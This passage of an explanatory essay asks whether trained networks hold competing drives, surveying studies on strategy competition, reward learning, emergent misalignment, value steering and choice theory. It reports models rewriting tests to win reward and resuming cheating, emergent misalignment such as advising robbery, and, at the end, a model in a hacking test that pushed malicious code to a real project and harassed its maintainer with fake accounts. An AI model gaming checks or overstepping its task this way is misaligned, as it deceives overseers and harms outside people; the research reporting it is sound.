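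The shared half also explains how in-context learning started. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made almost no progress for a long time. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had finished training on the original task. A second layer from a network that had been trained to use only the hybrid strategy also helped, but only if it was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged.

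Singh and colleagues summarize these results in a mathematical model with four sets of weights, a, b, c and d. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the hybrid strategy needs d, b and c. The model penalizes having both a and d. Because a is smaller, the network learns it faster, but if the hybrid strategy later achieves a lower loss, d grows and a shrinks to zero. If both strategies end up equally good, the one learned faster stays. The researchers therefore made in-context learning easier by using the identical image in both places, and in-context learning persisted, even in a 12-layer transformer.

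Here the strategy that eventually lost formed more easily because its rival was also developing. If the two had only competed, each would have formed more easily without the other. The result also makes it harder to say what fades when a shard loses, because the winner may depend on some of the same parts and keep them strong.

Training data can control when one strategy replaces another without determining which strategy comes next. In Liao and Liang's experiment, where it was unpredictable which of two equally accurate rules a model would learn, the models first learned a shortcut that copied the value at a fixed distance from the end. A circuit that looked up the right entry replaced the shortcut before step 1,000 when documents repeated the outdated value 16 times, but only around step 6,000 when they repeated it three times.

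### Competition for reward

In reinforcement learning, a strategy's growth depends on how its reward compares with the average. If an agent picks strategy i with probability pᵢ and that strategy earns an average reward of rᵢ, the basic update changes its logit in proportion to

pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where r̄ is the agent's average reward. Suppose a model uses two strategies equally often, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The average is 55%, so the pushes are 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 and −0.025. The second strategy declines even though half of its answers earn reward. A strategy that the model never uses has a probability of zero, so this update neither strengthens nor weakens it.

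In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained language models on math solutions in several formats, then rewarded them for correct answers to grade-school problems. The models quickly settled on one format, usually the one that had been most accurate. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, then switched almost entirely to the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the original training data, the model settled on that format instead, although it was less accurate at the start. The formula treats each strategy's success rate as fixed, but training can also improve the strategies at different speeds. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, some solutions in another format remained.

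A model can also learn to use different strategies for different problems. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suited one type of puzzle, but the model initially chose between them at random. During reinforcement learning, it learned to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. When 90% of the training puzzles suited forward reasoning, the model used that method about 90% of the time and still solved nearly all the puzzles that suited backward reasoning.

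The model reasoned backward less often because it had learned when to use that strategy. This fits the part of shard theory that treats values as dependent on context, and it shows that a drop in how often a model uses a strategy is weak evidence that the strategy has weakened.

### Erased or only masked?

A behavior that disappears during training may come back. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two language models could earn reward on programming problems by rewriting the tests. Their first attempts to do this failed, and after about ten training steps they switched to solving the problems properly. About 15 steps later they went back to rewriting the tests, now with a method that worked, and this behavior soon dominated.

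In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a model on programming tests with exploitable gaps. When they switched to a reward that required correct solutions, the cheating subsided, but the model could still identify the gaps when asked. It quickly resumed cheating when the flawed tests returned.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long the hidden ability lasts. They trained transformers on an artificial language in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways, then continued training on text that used only half of the expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions. But they still treated them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in a text, and this ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

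The two changes have different causes. The new data consistently push the model away from the missing expansions, so those updates add up in proportion to the number of steps. The internal representations drift because of random variation between batches of data, and random updates add up only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the behavior disappear three times as fast and the representations nine times as fast, and the measurements matched. When the researchers removed the pressure on expansions that were already unlikely, the representations faded on the same schedule as before, so suppressing the behavior did not cause the fading.

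The same thing happened in a transformer that learned English and French and was then trained only on English. By step 100, it had stopped writing good French, but its ability to represent French sentences declined only later. Before that decline, a little French text restored its French at once, but afterward relearning was much harder.

How deeply training suppresses a behavior also depends on the method. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, taught a 20-billion-parameter model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following false hints. The hints changed 70.3% of the answers it otherwise got right. Training on honest answers reduced this rate to 5.9%. Starting the model partway through a cheating response and rewarding it for recovering reduced the rate to 2.0%, and in most tests this improvement also held up better under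 further training. With a smaller model, however, training on honest answers held up better against extensive retraining to cheat.

The return of a behavior doesn't prove that its original circuit survived. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), training on unrelated material restored erased knowledge in a small network, mostly by reversing the changes that had erased it. But in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to change its behavior. Later training brought the old behavior back but reversed at most 2% of the edit in any run. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), a model likewise regained harmful behavior through other internal routes after researchers blocked the features that had produced it.

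### What happens to a shard that never triggers?

The French experiment is the closest test of whether an unused shard fades. The ability did fade, but because of random drift rather than as a direct effect of lacking reinforcement. Weight decay can speed up the fading. In its common form, it multiplies every weight at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight halves in about 7,000 steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, which is more typical of reinforcement learning on language models, 1,000 steps would shrink it by only 0.1%. An unused shard could therefore fade during long pretraining but survive a short period of reinforcement learning almost unchanged, especially if other circuits keep using some of its parts.

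Unlike shards, the memorizing and generalizing circuits compete to do the same task, as do the two labeling strategies. The memorizing and generalizing circuits even give the same answers on every training example. When one circuit or strategy replaces its rival, the network becomes more efficient or more accurate at that task. A candy-shard and a "be healthy" shard favor different outcomes, so the candy-shard couldn't replace the other by getting candy more efficiently.

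The circuits also have no control over their training. Chan's agentic shards gain power by keeping their rivals from triggering, but in most of these experiments the researchers chose every example. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model learns from its own answers. Even there, the problems came from a fixed list, so a backward-reasoning strategy could not cause the model to see more puzzles that suited it.

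## Do trained systems show conflict between goals?

A small network that navigates mazes is one of the clearest cases of two goals in one trained agent, because observers can see which goal it pursues. During training, the agent earned a reward for reaching cheese that was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) moved the cheese elsewhere and studied what the agent did. Alex Turner, who helped start shard theory, supervised the work.

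### Cheese or corner

The agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner. In 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the corner, if it was only a few steps from the fork, and if it was close to the fork in a straight line.

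An efficient agent would ignore the straight-line distance to the cheese, because walls can make nearby cheese hard to reach. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it, as shard theory would predict. But the evidence is fairly weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and in four of 12 similar networks this distance had no effect or a slightly opposite one.

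Two other networks, trained with the cheese only in the corner square or in the two-by-two area around it, didn't pursue cheese elsewhere in the maze. This may be gradient starvation, since heading for the corner already brought the reward.

Each of the 128 channels about halfway through the main network is a grid of activations that works roughly like a map of the maze. Eleven of them are most active where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

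Raising a single activation, out of 32,768, often drew the agent to the corresponding place in the maze and away from the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. That is consistent with the two goals' influences being added together, since the edit draws the agent one way while the corner still draws it another. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

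The researchers also calculated how the network's activity changed when cheese was present. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the corner strengthened the corner's pull, but subtracting it didn't weaken that pull. In one maze, they subtracted the cheese difference and added the corner difference at the same time, and both effects appeared.

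These one-sided results are compatible with adding, because under a softmax, raising the logit of an already likely option or lowering that of an already unlikely one barely changes its probability. Suppose the cheese route's logit is 3 higher than the corner route's, so the agent takes the cheese route 95% of the time. Increasing the gap by 3 raises that figure only to 99.8%, while decreasing the gap by 3 lowers it to 50%.

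Adding the two goals' influences fits the maze results best, but winner-take-all remains possible, because weakening the cheese goal would send the agent to the corner in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two by gradually strengthening the losing goal and checking whether the logits at the fork change before that goal wins. Nothing in the results suggests that one goal suppresses the other, or that either responds to what the other might do.

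### Contradictory instructions

A language model can face a conflict when a developer and a user ask for incompatible things. The developer's request comes in a system instruction, which is normally supposed to take priority. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as one to answer in JSON (a data format) and one to answer in plain English. In each test, one instruction came from the developer and the other from the user.

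Without a conflict, every model followed either kind of instruction at least 94% of the time. With a conflict, the share of responses that followed the developer ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%. In the simplest form of the conflict, Llama followed the developer's instruction 29 percentage points less often than it followed the same instruction when both instructions came from the user.

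A probe that read Llama's activity just before it answered nevertheless predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Predictions based only on which instructions conflicted and how they were worded were 80% accurate. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the probe's result as a readable signal of how the model settles the conflict. The probe predicts the outcome, so this signal is not a record of the losing instruction. They acknowledge that any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases.

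Steering gives better evidence that the losing instruction is still present. On four of the conflicts, the researchers pushed Llama's activity in a direction associated with following the developer. Compliance with the developer rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding garbled responses. When the conflict was between bulleted and numbered lists, or between opening with "Hello" and "Greetings", the push worked whichever of the two the developer had asked for. Because the push was the same either way, the model must have taken the word or format from the developer's instruction, which it would usually have overridden.

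For the other two conflicts, the push worked in only one direction. It could get Llama to follow the developer's request for plain English, but not a request for JSON. The direction may therefore partly favor certain kinds of output rather than the developer's side. The present-tense check also wrongly counted some future-tense answers as compliant, because it mostly just checked that there were no past-tense verbs.

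A losing influence can remain available without affecting the answer. The same seems to hold for conflicts over facts. In one of the audio models that Cho and colleagues studied, text had much more influence than a recording that contradicted it, but this advantage disappeared when the recording came last.

Both adding and winner-take-all fit these results. Adding predicts that stronger wording should help the losing side, and a more authoritative system instruction did raise compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b. But it had almost no effect on Llama, and winner-take-all could also produce a gradual change in the average if different prompts switched from one outcome to the other at different points. The experiments don't show whether the user's instruction weakens the model's internal representation of the developer's instruction, as suppression would require.

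The experiments couldn't have revealed much bargaining, because the instructions were chosen to be incompatible. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its responses, but it followed an instruction almost equally often whether or not the instruction was in the system message.

The models also probably don't have a single goal of obeying the developer. A probe trained on one category of conflict, such as formatting, averaged 50% on other categories in Qwen2.5-7B, which is no better than chance, and 56% in gpt-oss-20b.

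### Personas strengthened and weakened by training

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it malicious in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, after OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared the model's internal features before and after such training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many features, in this case 2.1 million.

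One feature, which normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several features for sarcasm had similar effects.

These features seem to influence different kinds of misbehavior. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. No single feature produced the same pattern of behavior as the misaligned models. This looks more like a mixture of personas than one completely dominant persona, although different personas could also have been dominant on different prompts.

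The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, though tests still found no misalignment at that level. Visible misbehavior required 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. This gap could occur if features simply add their effects to the logits. If a malicious answer has a probability of 0.1%, raising its logit by 2 increases the probability to only about 0.7%, which a test could easily miss. But the gap would look the same if another feature were suppressing the toxic persona.

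In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked for a feature of this kind among those that had become less active. The feature that had weakened most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and responds to clear explanatory writing. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, but weakening it in the original model caused only limited misalignment. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as drivers of bad behavior and the assistant features as protection against it.

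This is the strongest evidence for suppression among these studies, but features whose effects simply add together can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose the original model gives a helpful answer a logit of 6, a whimsical one 2 and a malicious one 0. Weakening the assistant feature lowers the helpful answer to 0, leaving the whimsical one most likely, while strengthening the toxic persona raises the malicious one to 6. After harmful training, the helpful and malicious answers both have a logit of 3, and restoring the assistant feature raises the helpful one by 6, to 9.

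| | Helpful | Whimsical | Malicious | Chance of a malicious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Assistant feature weakened | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10.7% |
| Toxic persona strengthened | 6 | 2 | 6 | 49.5% |
| After harmful training | 3 | 2 | 3 | 42.2% |
| Assistant feature restored | 9 | 2 | 3 | 0.2% |

No feature in this example acts on another. Weakening the assistant feature mostly makes the model whimsical, and OpenAI found that it made the real model's answers "creative, abstract, and whimsical". To show that the assistant feature suppresses the toxic persona feature, researchers would need to find that restoring the first makes the second less active. Training lowered the assistant feature and raised the toxic persona feature, but it could have changed each directly, because both changes reduced the same loss. Wang and colleagues say that understanding how the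 features interact may require studying circuits.

Other studies support parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that, in other models, harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play and weakened those for refusal and the assistant's identity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant persona directions before any harmful training and concluded that the training uses them.

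*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful training may damage a model's ability to keep its personas apart, rather than shift influence from one to another. If so, the personas may not be competing. The paper proposes adding a training objective that preserves how the model plays each persona, then checking whether the assistant still becomes harmful.

### Honesty against helpfulness

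*Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) comes closest to studying a conflict between values inside a language model. Che and Wu wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other. In one, a user who has never been to a cousin's cafe asks for a five-star review of it, so helpfulness conflicts with honesty. Another model scored each response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value. Che and Wu then looked for internal activity that predicted the difference between the two scores.

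In the simplest version of their method, the predicted lead of value i over value j is

(λᵢ − λⱼ) × z.

Here z is a number read from the model's activity on that request and response, and λ is a fixed number for each value. After fitting these numbers on some pairs of values, Che and Wu predicted which value would win in pairs they had left out. The average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models, and chance would be 0.5.

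Pushing the activity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in opposite directions along this axis changed the difference between the two values' scores by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 3.2 for random directions. The effect was small for honesty against a user's long-term well-being, which resembles a conflict between honesty and kindness.

The method assumed, rather than found, that each value contributes a score and that the scores are added. The formula also leaves little room for separate values. Suppose λ is 0.5 for privacy, 0.2 for honesty and −0.6 for helpfulness. If z rises from 1 to 2, privacy's lead over helpfulness doubles from 1.1 to 2.2, and honesty's doubles from 0.8 to 1.6. One value can't become more active without the others changing too, whereas different contexts are supposed to trigger different shards. Allowing a second number alongside z improved the predictions very little.

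The axis may therefore represent a general choice between doing what the user wants and holding back. It worked best for conflicts involving helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and less well for conflicts between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. Most of its predictive power remained after Che and Wu removed a direction associated with refusal, so it is more than a refusal signal.

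The predictions covered only responses in which one value clearly prevailed. For conflicts between protective values, fewer than half of the Qwen models' responses met this condition. The others may include compromises, which would be the most useful cases for distinguishing additive from winner-take-all competition. Che and Wu say that further causal tests are needed to identify the mechanism the models use, and their results can't show which kind of competition is involved.

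Removing parts of a model could test for conflict more directly. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) located attention heads whose activity distinguished honest answers from false ones, harmless from harmful, and helpful from unhelpful. Nearly switching off the 15% of heads most associated with honesty reduced Llama-3.1-8B's honesty score from 0.61 to 0.14, while doing the same to random heads reduced it to 0.41.

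Removing the attention heads for helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness tended to impair the other two values as well, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between the groups of heads. If honesty had been suppressing helpfulness, removing its heads might have made the model more helpful. In most heads shared by honesty and harmlessness, the directions for the two values were close to perpendicular, so a change along one would barely affect the other. Only a few heads had partly opposed directions. These results fit the values' effects adding together better than one value suppressing another, but the tests didn't use requests on which the values conflict.

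### What a steering direction controls

Most of these studies identify a direction in a network's activity and name it after a value or persona. Pushing the activity along that direction may change behavior as expected without acting on that value specifically. Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, using directions for Kantian ethics, which judges acts by the rules they follow, and utilitarianism, which judges them by the welfare they produce.

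Each direction came from comparing a model's activity when it was told to apply that theory with its activity under a neutral instruction. Telling three models to apply one theory made their answers more typical of that theory and less typical of the other. But pushing the models' activity along either direction changed both typicality scores in much the same way, and sometimes the two directions produced answers that were identical word for word.

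Xu and Sun explain this by splitting the directions into a shared part s and a part d that distinguishes them:

Kantian direction = s + d, utilitarian direction = s − d.

The part that distinguished each direction from the others made up only 5% to 8% of its squared length. The rest mostly corresponded to a request to apply an ethical theory, regardless of which one. Directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had much less in common, and steering with them did separate the two tones. So unless researchers compare an "honesty" direction with directions for competing values, they can't rule out that it also controls something broader, such as a cautious style.

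Steering experiments are also weak evidence that a network combines its values by adding them, because the researchers add the extra influence themselves. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found that the effect of steering along a value's direction grows in proportion to the steering strength. This shows how the network responds to one extra influence, but not how two of its own values combine.

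*Steering Geometry* (2026) instead compares the directions for different values with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of which human values are compatible and which conflict. The match was closer in larger and newer models, and weaker in models trained to follow instructions. Even a perfect match would show only that a model represents how the values are related, because a model could represent the conflict between power and benevolence without having either as a goal.

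Some directions affect important choices without resembling goals. The Decoder reports that a model cheated on tasks more often when Anthropic researchers strengthened a direction for desperation, and less often when they strengthened one for calm. Desperation can change how an agent pursues a goal, but it doesn't specify an outcome to pursue.

The maze agent's cheese channels come closer to representing a goal, because editing them changes where the agent tries to go, and it then finds a route there. But the agent doesn't protect this goal from its tendency to head for the corner, whereas a subagent would.

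## What behavior would distinguish competing drives from a single goal?

The maze agent's two goals are easy to tell apart because they lead to different places. For most agents, an observer has only a record of choices. An observer who assumes enough drives can explain any record, and a single utility function, if complicated enough, can reproduce any choices that competing drives produce. Choices are therefore evidence for or against competing drives only under a hypothesis that limits how many drives there are, how they combine or what they respond to.

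### Enough selves can explain anything

In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider an agent that picks one option from every menu that can be made from a set of options. A single ranking explains its choices only if an option chosen from a menu is still chosen when other options are removed from that menu. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns of choice fit a single ranking.

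Suppose an agent plays when it could eat, play or sleep, but eats when it could only eat or play. No single ranking of the options fits both choices, but two rankings do if the agent uses each for some sets of options: "eat, sleep, play" and "play, sleep, eat". These two rankings fit every pattern of choices in which the agent doesn't sleep when all three options are available. The first explains any choice to eat, and the second any choice to play. If the agent sleeps, either eating or playing must be unavailable, and the ranking that starts with the missing option explains the choice.

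The same construction works for any number of options N, so N − 1 rankings are always enough. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, as the number of options grows, almost all patterns need that many. With 20 options, their bound implies that 18 or fewer rankings can fit fewer than 0.2% of patterns. An account of choices among 20 options is therefore informative if it needs only two rankings, but not if it needs 19, since 19 rankings can fit any pattern.

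The number of rankings may still be a poor guide to the number of motives. Some diners always order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they assume the cheapest is bad. Explaining this habit takes three rankings for a list of eight wines. When there are many candidates, explaining a voter who always picks the middle one on a left-right scale takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed motives that the voter balances in every choice might be a better explanation. Their method can't find such a balance because it uses only one ranking to explain each choice.

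Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, study agents whose selves all influence every choice. They show that even a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine usually has no testable implications unless it also limits the number of selves. The number of selves that is sure to be enough to explain an agent's choices grows in proportion to the number of violations of the condition about smaller menus. In a 2012 version of the paper, they found that five selves per violation are generally enough, under an added condition about the scale of utilities.

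A single utility function is just as flexible if it can rank a choice together with its circumstances. It could give a score of 1 to whatever a committee would pick from the current menu and 0 to everything else. Sometimes a simple function is enough. Kalai and colleagues describe a person who takes the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise the most selfish one. One ranking produces the same choices, even though the rule seems to involve two motives. It lists the sufficiently moral options first, from most to least moral, and then the others from most to least selfish.

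### Four hypotheses that can be tested

Four narrower hypotheses do make predictions. If the agent has one fixed goal, it maximizes the expected value of a single utility function over outcomes, which does not depend on which options are available or what happened earlier. If drives are summed, each has its own fixed utility function, and the agent maximizes a fixed weighted sum of these functions. If drives take turns, the context determines which one fully controls the agent. If drives bargain, each can refuse a plan that leaves it worse off than disagreement would. The table leaves out random errors, which could occur under all four hypotheses.

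| Test | One fixed goal | Summed drives | Drives that take turns | Drives that bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option the agent doesn't choose | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice by triggering another drive | Can change the choice under some bargaining rules |
| Refusing to trade in either direction | No | No | Yes, if holding an item triggers the drive that favors it | Yes, if each drive has a veto |
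| Strictly preferring a coin flip to both outcomes | No | No | No | Yes, under the Nash solution |
| Avoiding situations that trigger a rival drive | No | No | Yes, if the drive in control has foresight | Yes, if the rival would gain bargaining power |
| Wasteful oscillation or delay | No | Only if drives mispredict one another | Oscillation, if the triggers alternate | Delay, if the drives can't agree |
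| Removing one drive | No separate drive to remove | The other drives' contributions stay the same | Changes only the contexts that drive controlled | The other drives stop making concessions to it |

An agent that adds up its drives with fixed weights behaves almost exactly like an agent with one fixed goal, because a weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function. Watching the agent choose can't separate the two hypotheses unless the drives mispredict one another. Otherwise, someone has to intervene on the agent's internal parts to tell which hypothesis is right.

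**Adding an option.** De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, show how bargaining can make an unchosen option matter. Suppose apartment B is closer to work than apartment A, but A is near better schools. Apartment C is even closer to work than B and has the worst schools of all. Each drive gives an apartment one point for every available apartment that it ranks lower, and the agent picks the apartment whose lower score is highest:

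| Apartment | Points from the commute-drive | Points from the school-drive | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without C, apartments A and B tie. Adding C makes B the winner, although nobody wants C. In experiments, people often move toward the middle option in this way. They also move toward B when C is worse than B in both respects but worse than A in only one, and the same rule predicts this. The Nash solution would predict neither effect if the disagreement point stayed the same.

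An agent with a single goal can also show these effects if the menu carries information. Kalai and colleagues discuss a diner who picks chicken over steak, but switches to steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. The frog's legs might trigger another drive, or they might suggest that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. In a market version of this explanation, buyers learn from what the seller offers. De Clippel and Eliaz reply that people show the effects even in experiments with no seller.

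Their theory is also a multi-self hypothesis that can fail, because it allows only two selves and fixes the rule that combines them. If the agent always picks A over B when only those two are available, both selves must rank A higher. An agent that always picked A over B and B over C, but not A over C, would therefore refute the theory. When an agent's choices fit the theory, they largely reveal the two rankings, but not which self has which ranking or how each self ranks options that don't affect the result.

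The committee in *Why Subagents?* keeps whichever pizza topping it has because any member can veto a trade. An agent with a single goal would also keep its topping if switching took some effort. But if it likes both toppings, it should accept a large enough offer, such as ten mushroom pizzas for one pepperoni, whereas a committee member that cares only about pepperoni would still veto the trade.

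An agent whose drives bargain with each other may prefer a coin flip between two outcomes to getting either one for certain, as in the student example under the Nash solution. But an agent with a single goal can also benefit from randomizing. A soccer player who only wants to score a penalty should choose a side at random, because a predictable shot is easier to save. A test therefore needs a choice in which being unpredictable has no benefit.

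**Avoiding triggers.** One test for competing drives is whether an agent will give something up to keep a temptation out of sight, as with the hidden Oreo. An agent with one goal might also do this if resisting took effort, or if giving in threatened to change the goal itself.

A single goal can explain both oscillation and delay. An animal that alternates between food and water may have the single goal of staying healthy, since each extra mouthful of either one helps less than the last. Waiting can also serve a single goal when it brings information. Competing drives are a better explanation when the behavior fails by every relevant standard, as when the animal walks most of the way to the water, turns back toward the food and reaches neither.

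**Removing a drive.** A single planner might store a separate value for each kind of outcome, so erasing the value of juice would look like removing a juice-drive. The effect on other behavior could be more revealing. If a person detours around a candy store because they foresee that a candy-drive would take over, they should stop detouring once they learn the drive is gone. If they continue, the detour is probably a habit.

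### Coherent answers from language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) present the largest body of evidence for a single utility function in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would count as indifferent.

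They then gave each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and fitted the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the first 84% of the time. The formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles. Random answers would produce a cycle in 25% of triples, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models.

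The consistent ranking is good evidence against values that settle each pair of outcomes by majority votes that produce cycles, but not against summed drives, which would also rank outcomes consistently. A probe recovered the utilities from the models' internal activity, again more accurately in larger models, but each number it recovered could be the sum of several drives.

The questions were also unlikely to reveal other kinds of conflict. The models saw only two options at a time, so the effect of adding a third wasn't tested. They had to answer "A" or "B" and started with neither outcome, so they couldn't refuse to trade. Every question also had the same format. If that format always triggered the same drive, drives that take turns could look like a single goal.

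Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. We would expect this whether a model has one fixed goal or sums several drives. But they report an average error over many lotteries, which could hide a preference for coin flips in the few cases where two important values conflict.

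Their results on delayed rewards fit a fixed goal less well. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of up to five years. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential curve fitted poorly, and the hyperbolic fit improved with model size. An agent that discounts hyperbolically can reverse its choices as time passes, as in Ainslie's examples. However, the money was hypothetical and the researchers didn't repeat the same choice at a later date, so the models may have been reproducing a pattern from human writing.

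Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially their strong ones. An agent with a single goal should also dislike losing it, so this result doesn't show that one drive is guarding against another. Mazeika and colleagues add that it doesn't show present models actively resisting such changes.

### Do the rankings affect behavior?

A consistent ranking isn't necessarily a goal. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first reproduced the finding of consistent rankings in seven models. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either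 the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Judges preferred the version written after a direct appeal for effort 77% of the time, so the models could do better work. They could also respond to a promised outcome, since work done when the sponsor would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no promised outcome.

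These results seriously weaken the case for inferring goals from a coherent ranking. They don't refute the coherence or show that the models lack drives. A drive triggered only by questions about preferences would produce the same results, as would an ability to rank outcomes that has nothing to do with motivation. The second explanation is simpler, and it fits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models' rankings resemble one another, which they attribute to overlapping training data.

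In their own test of behavior, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The two studies may differ because naming a painting is much closer to stating a preference than writing a better essay is.

Other researchers infer preferences from what models do. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain outcomes, and the preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites one study that found only moderate coherence in such choices and another in which different models stated nearly identical values but often acted against them. It also criticizes a 2025 comparison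 by Gu, Wang and Han for measuring "revealed" preferences with another hypothetical question instead of a choice the model had reason to think was real.

A gap between the values a model states and the values it acts on could mean that different drives control speech and action, or just that the model describes itself badly. Inconsistency can arise even when a model's own values aren't involved. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate other people's preferences. If a person would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, they should want $10 to accept the clock instead of the lamp. The models' estimates broke such rules, and no single utility function could represent them faithfully. The most likely cause is poor estimation, so researchers need to rule this out before they attribute a model's inconsistent choices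 to competing drives.

### An attack the model judged harmful

A much more serious gap between judgment and action appeared in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. In one run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

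In October, the institute reported experiments that replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The researchers stopped the model just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during long tasks. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

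With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when it continued working, it still prepared or attempted an attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in only three of 25 runs. The model could therefore respond to the summary, and a direct prohibition usually stopped the attacks even though information about harm had not.

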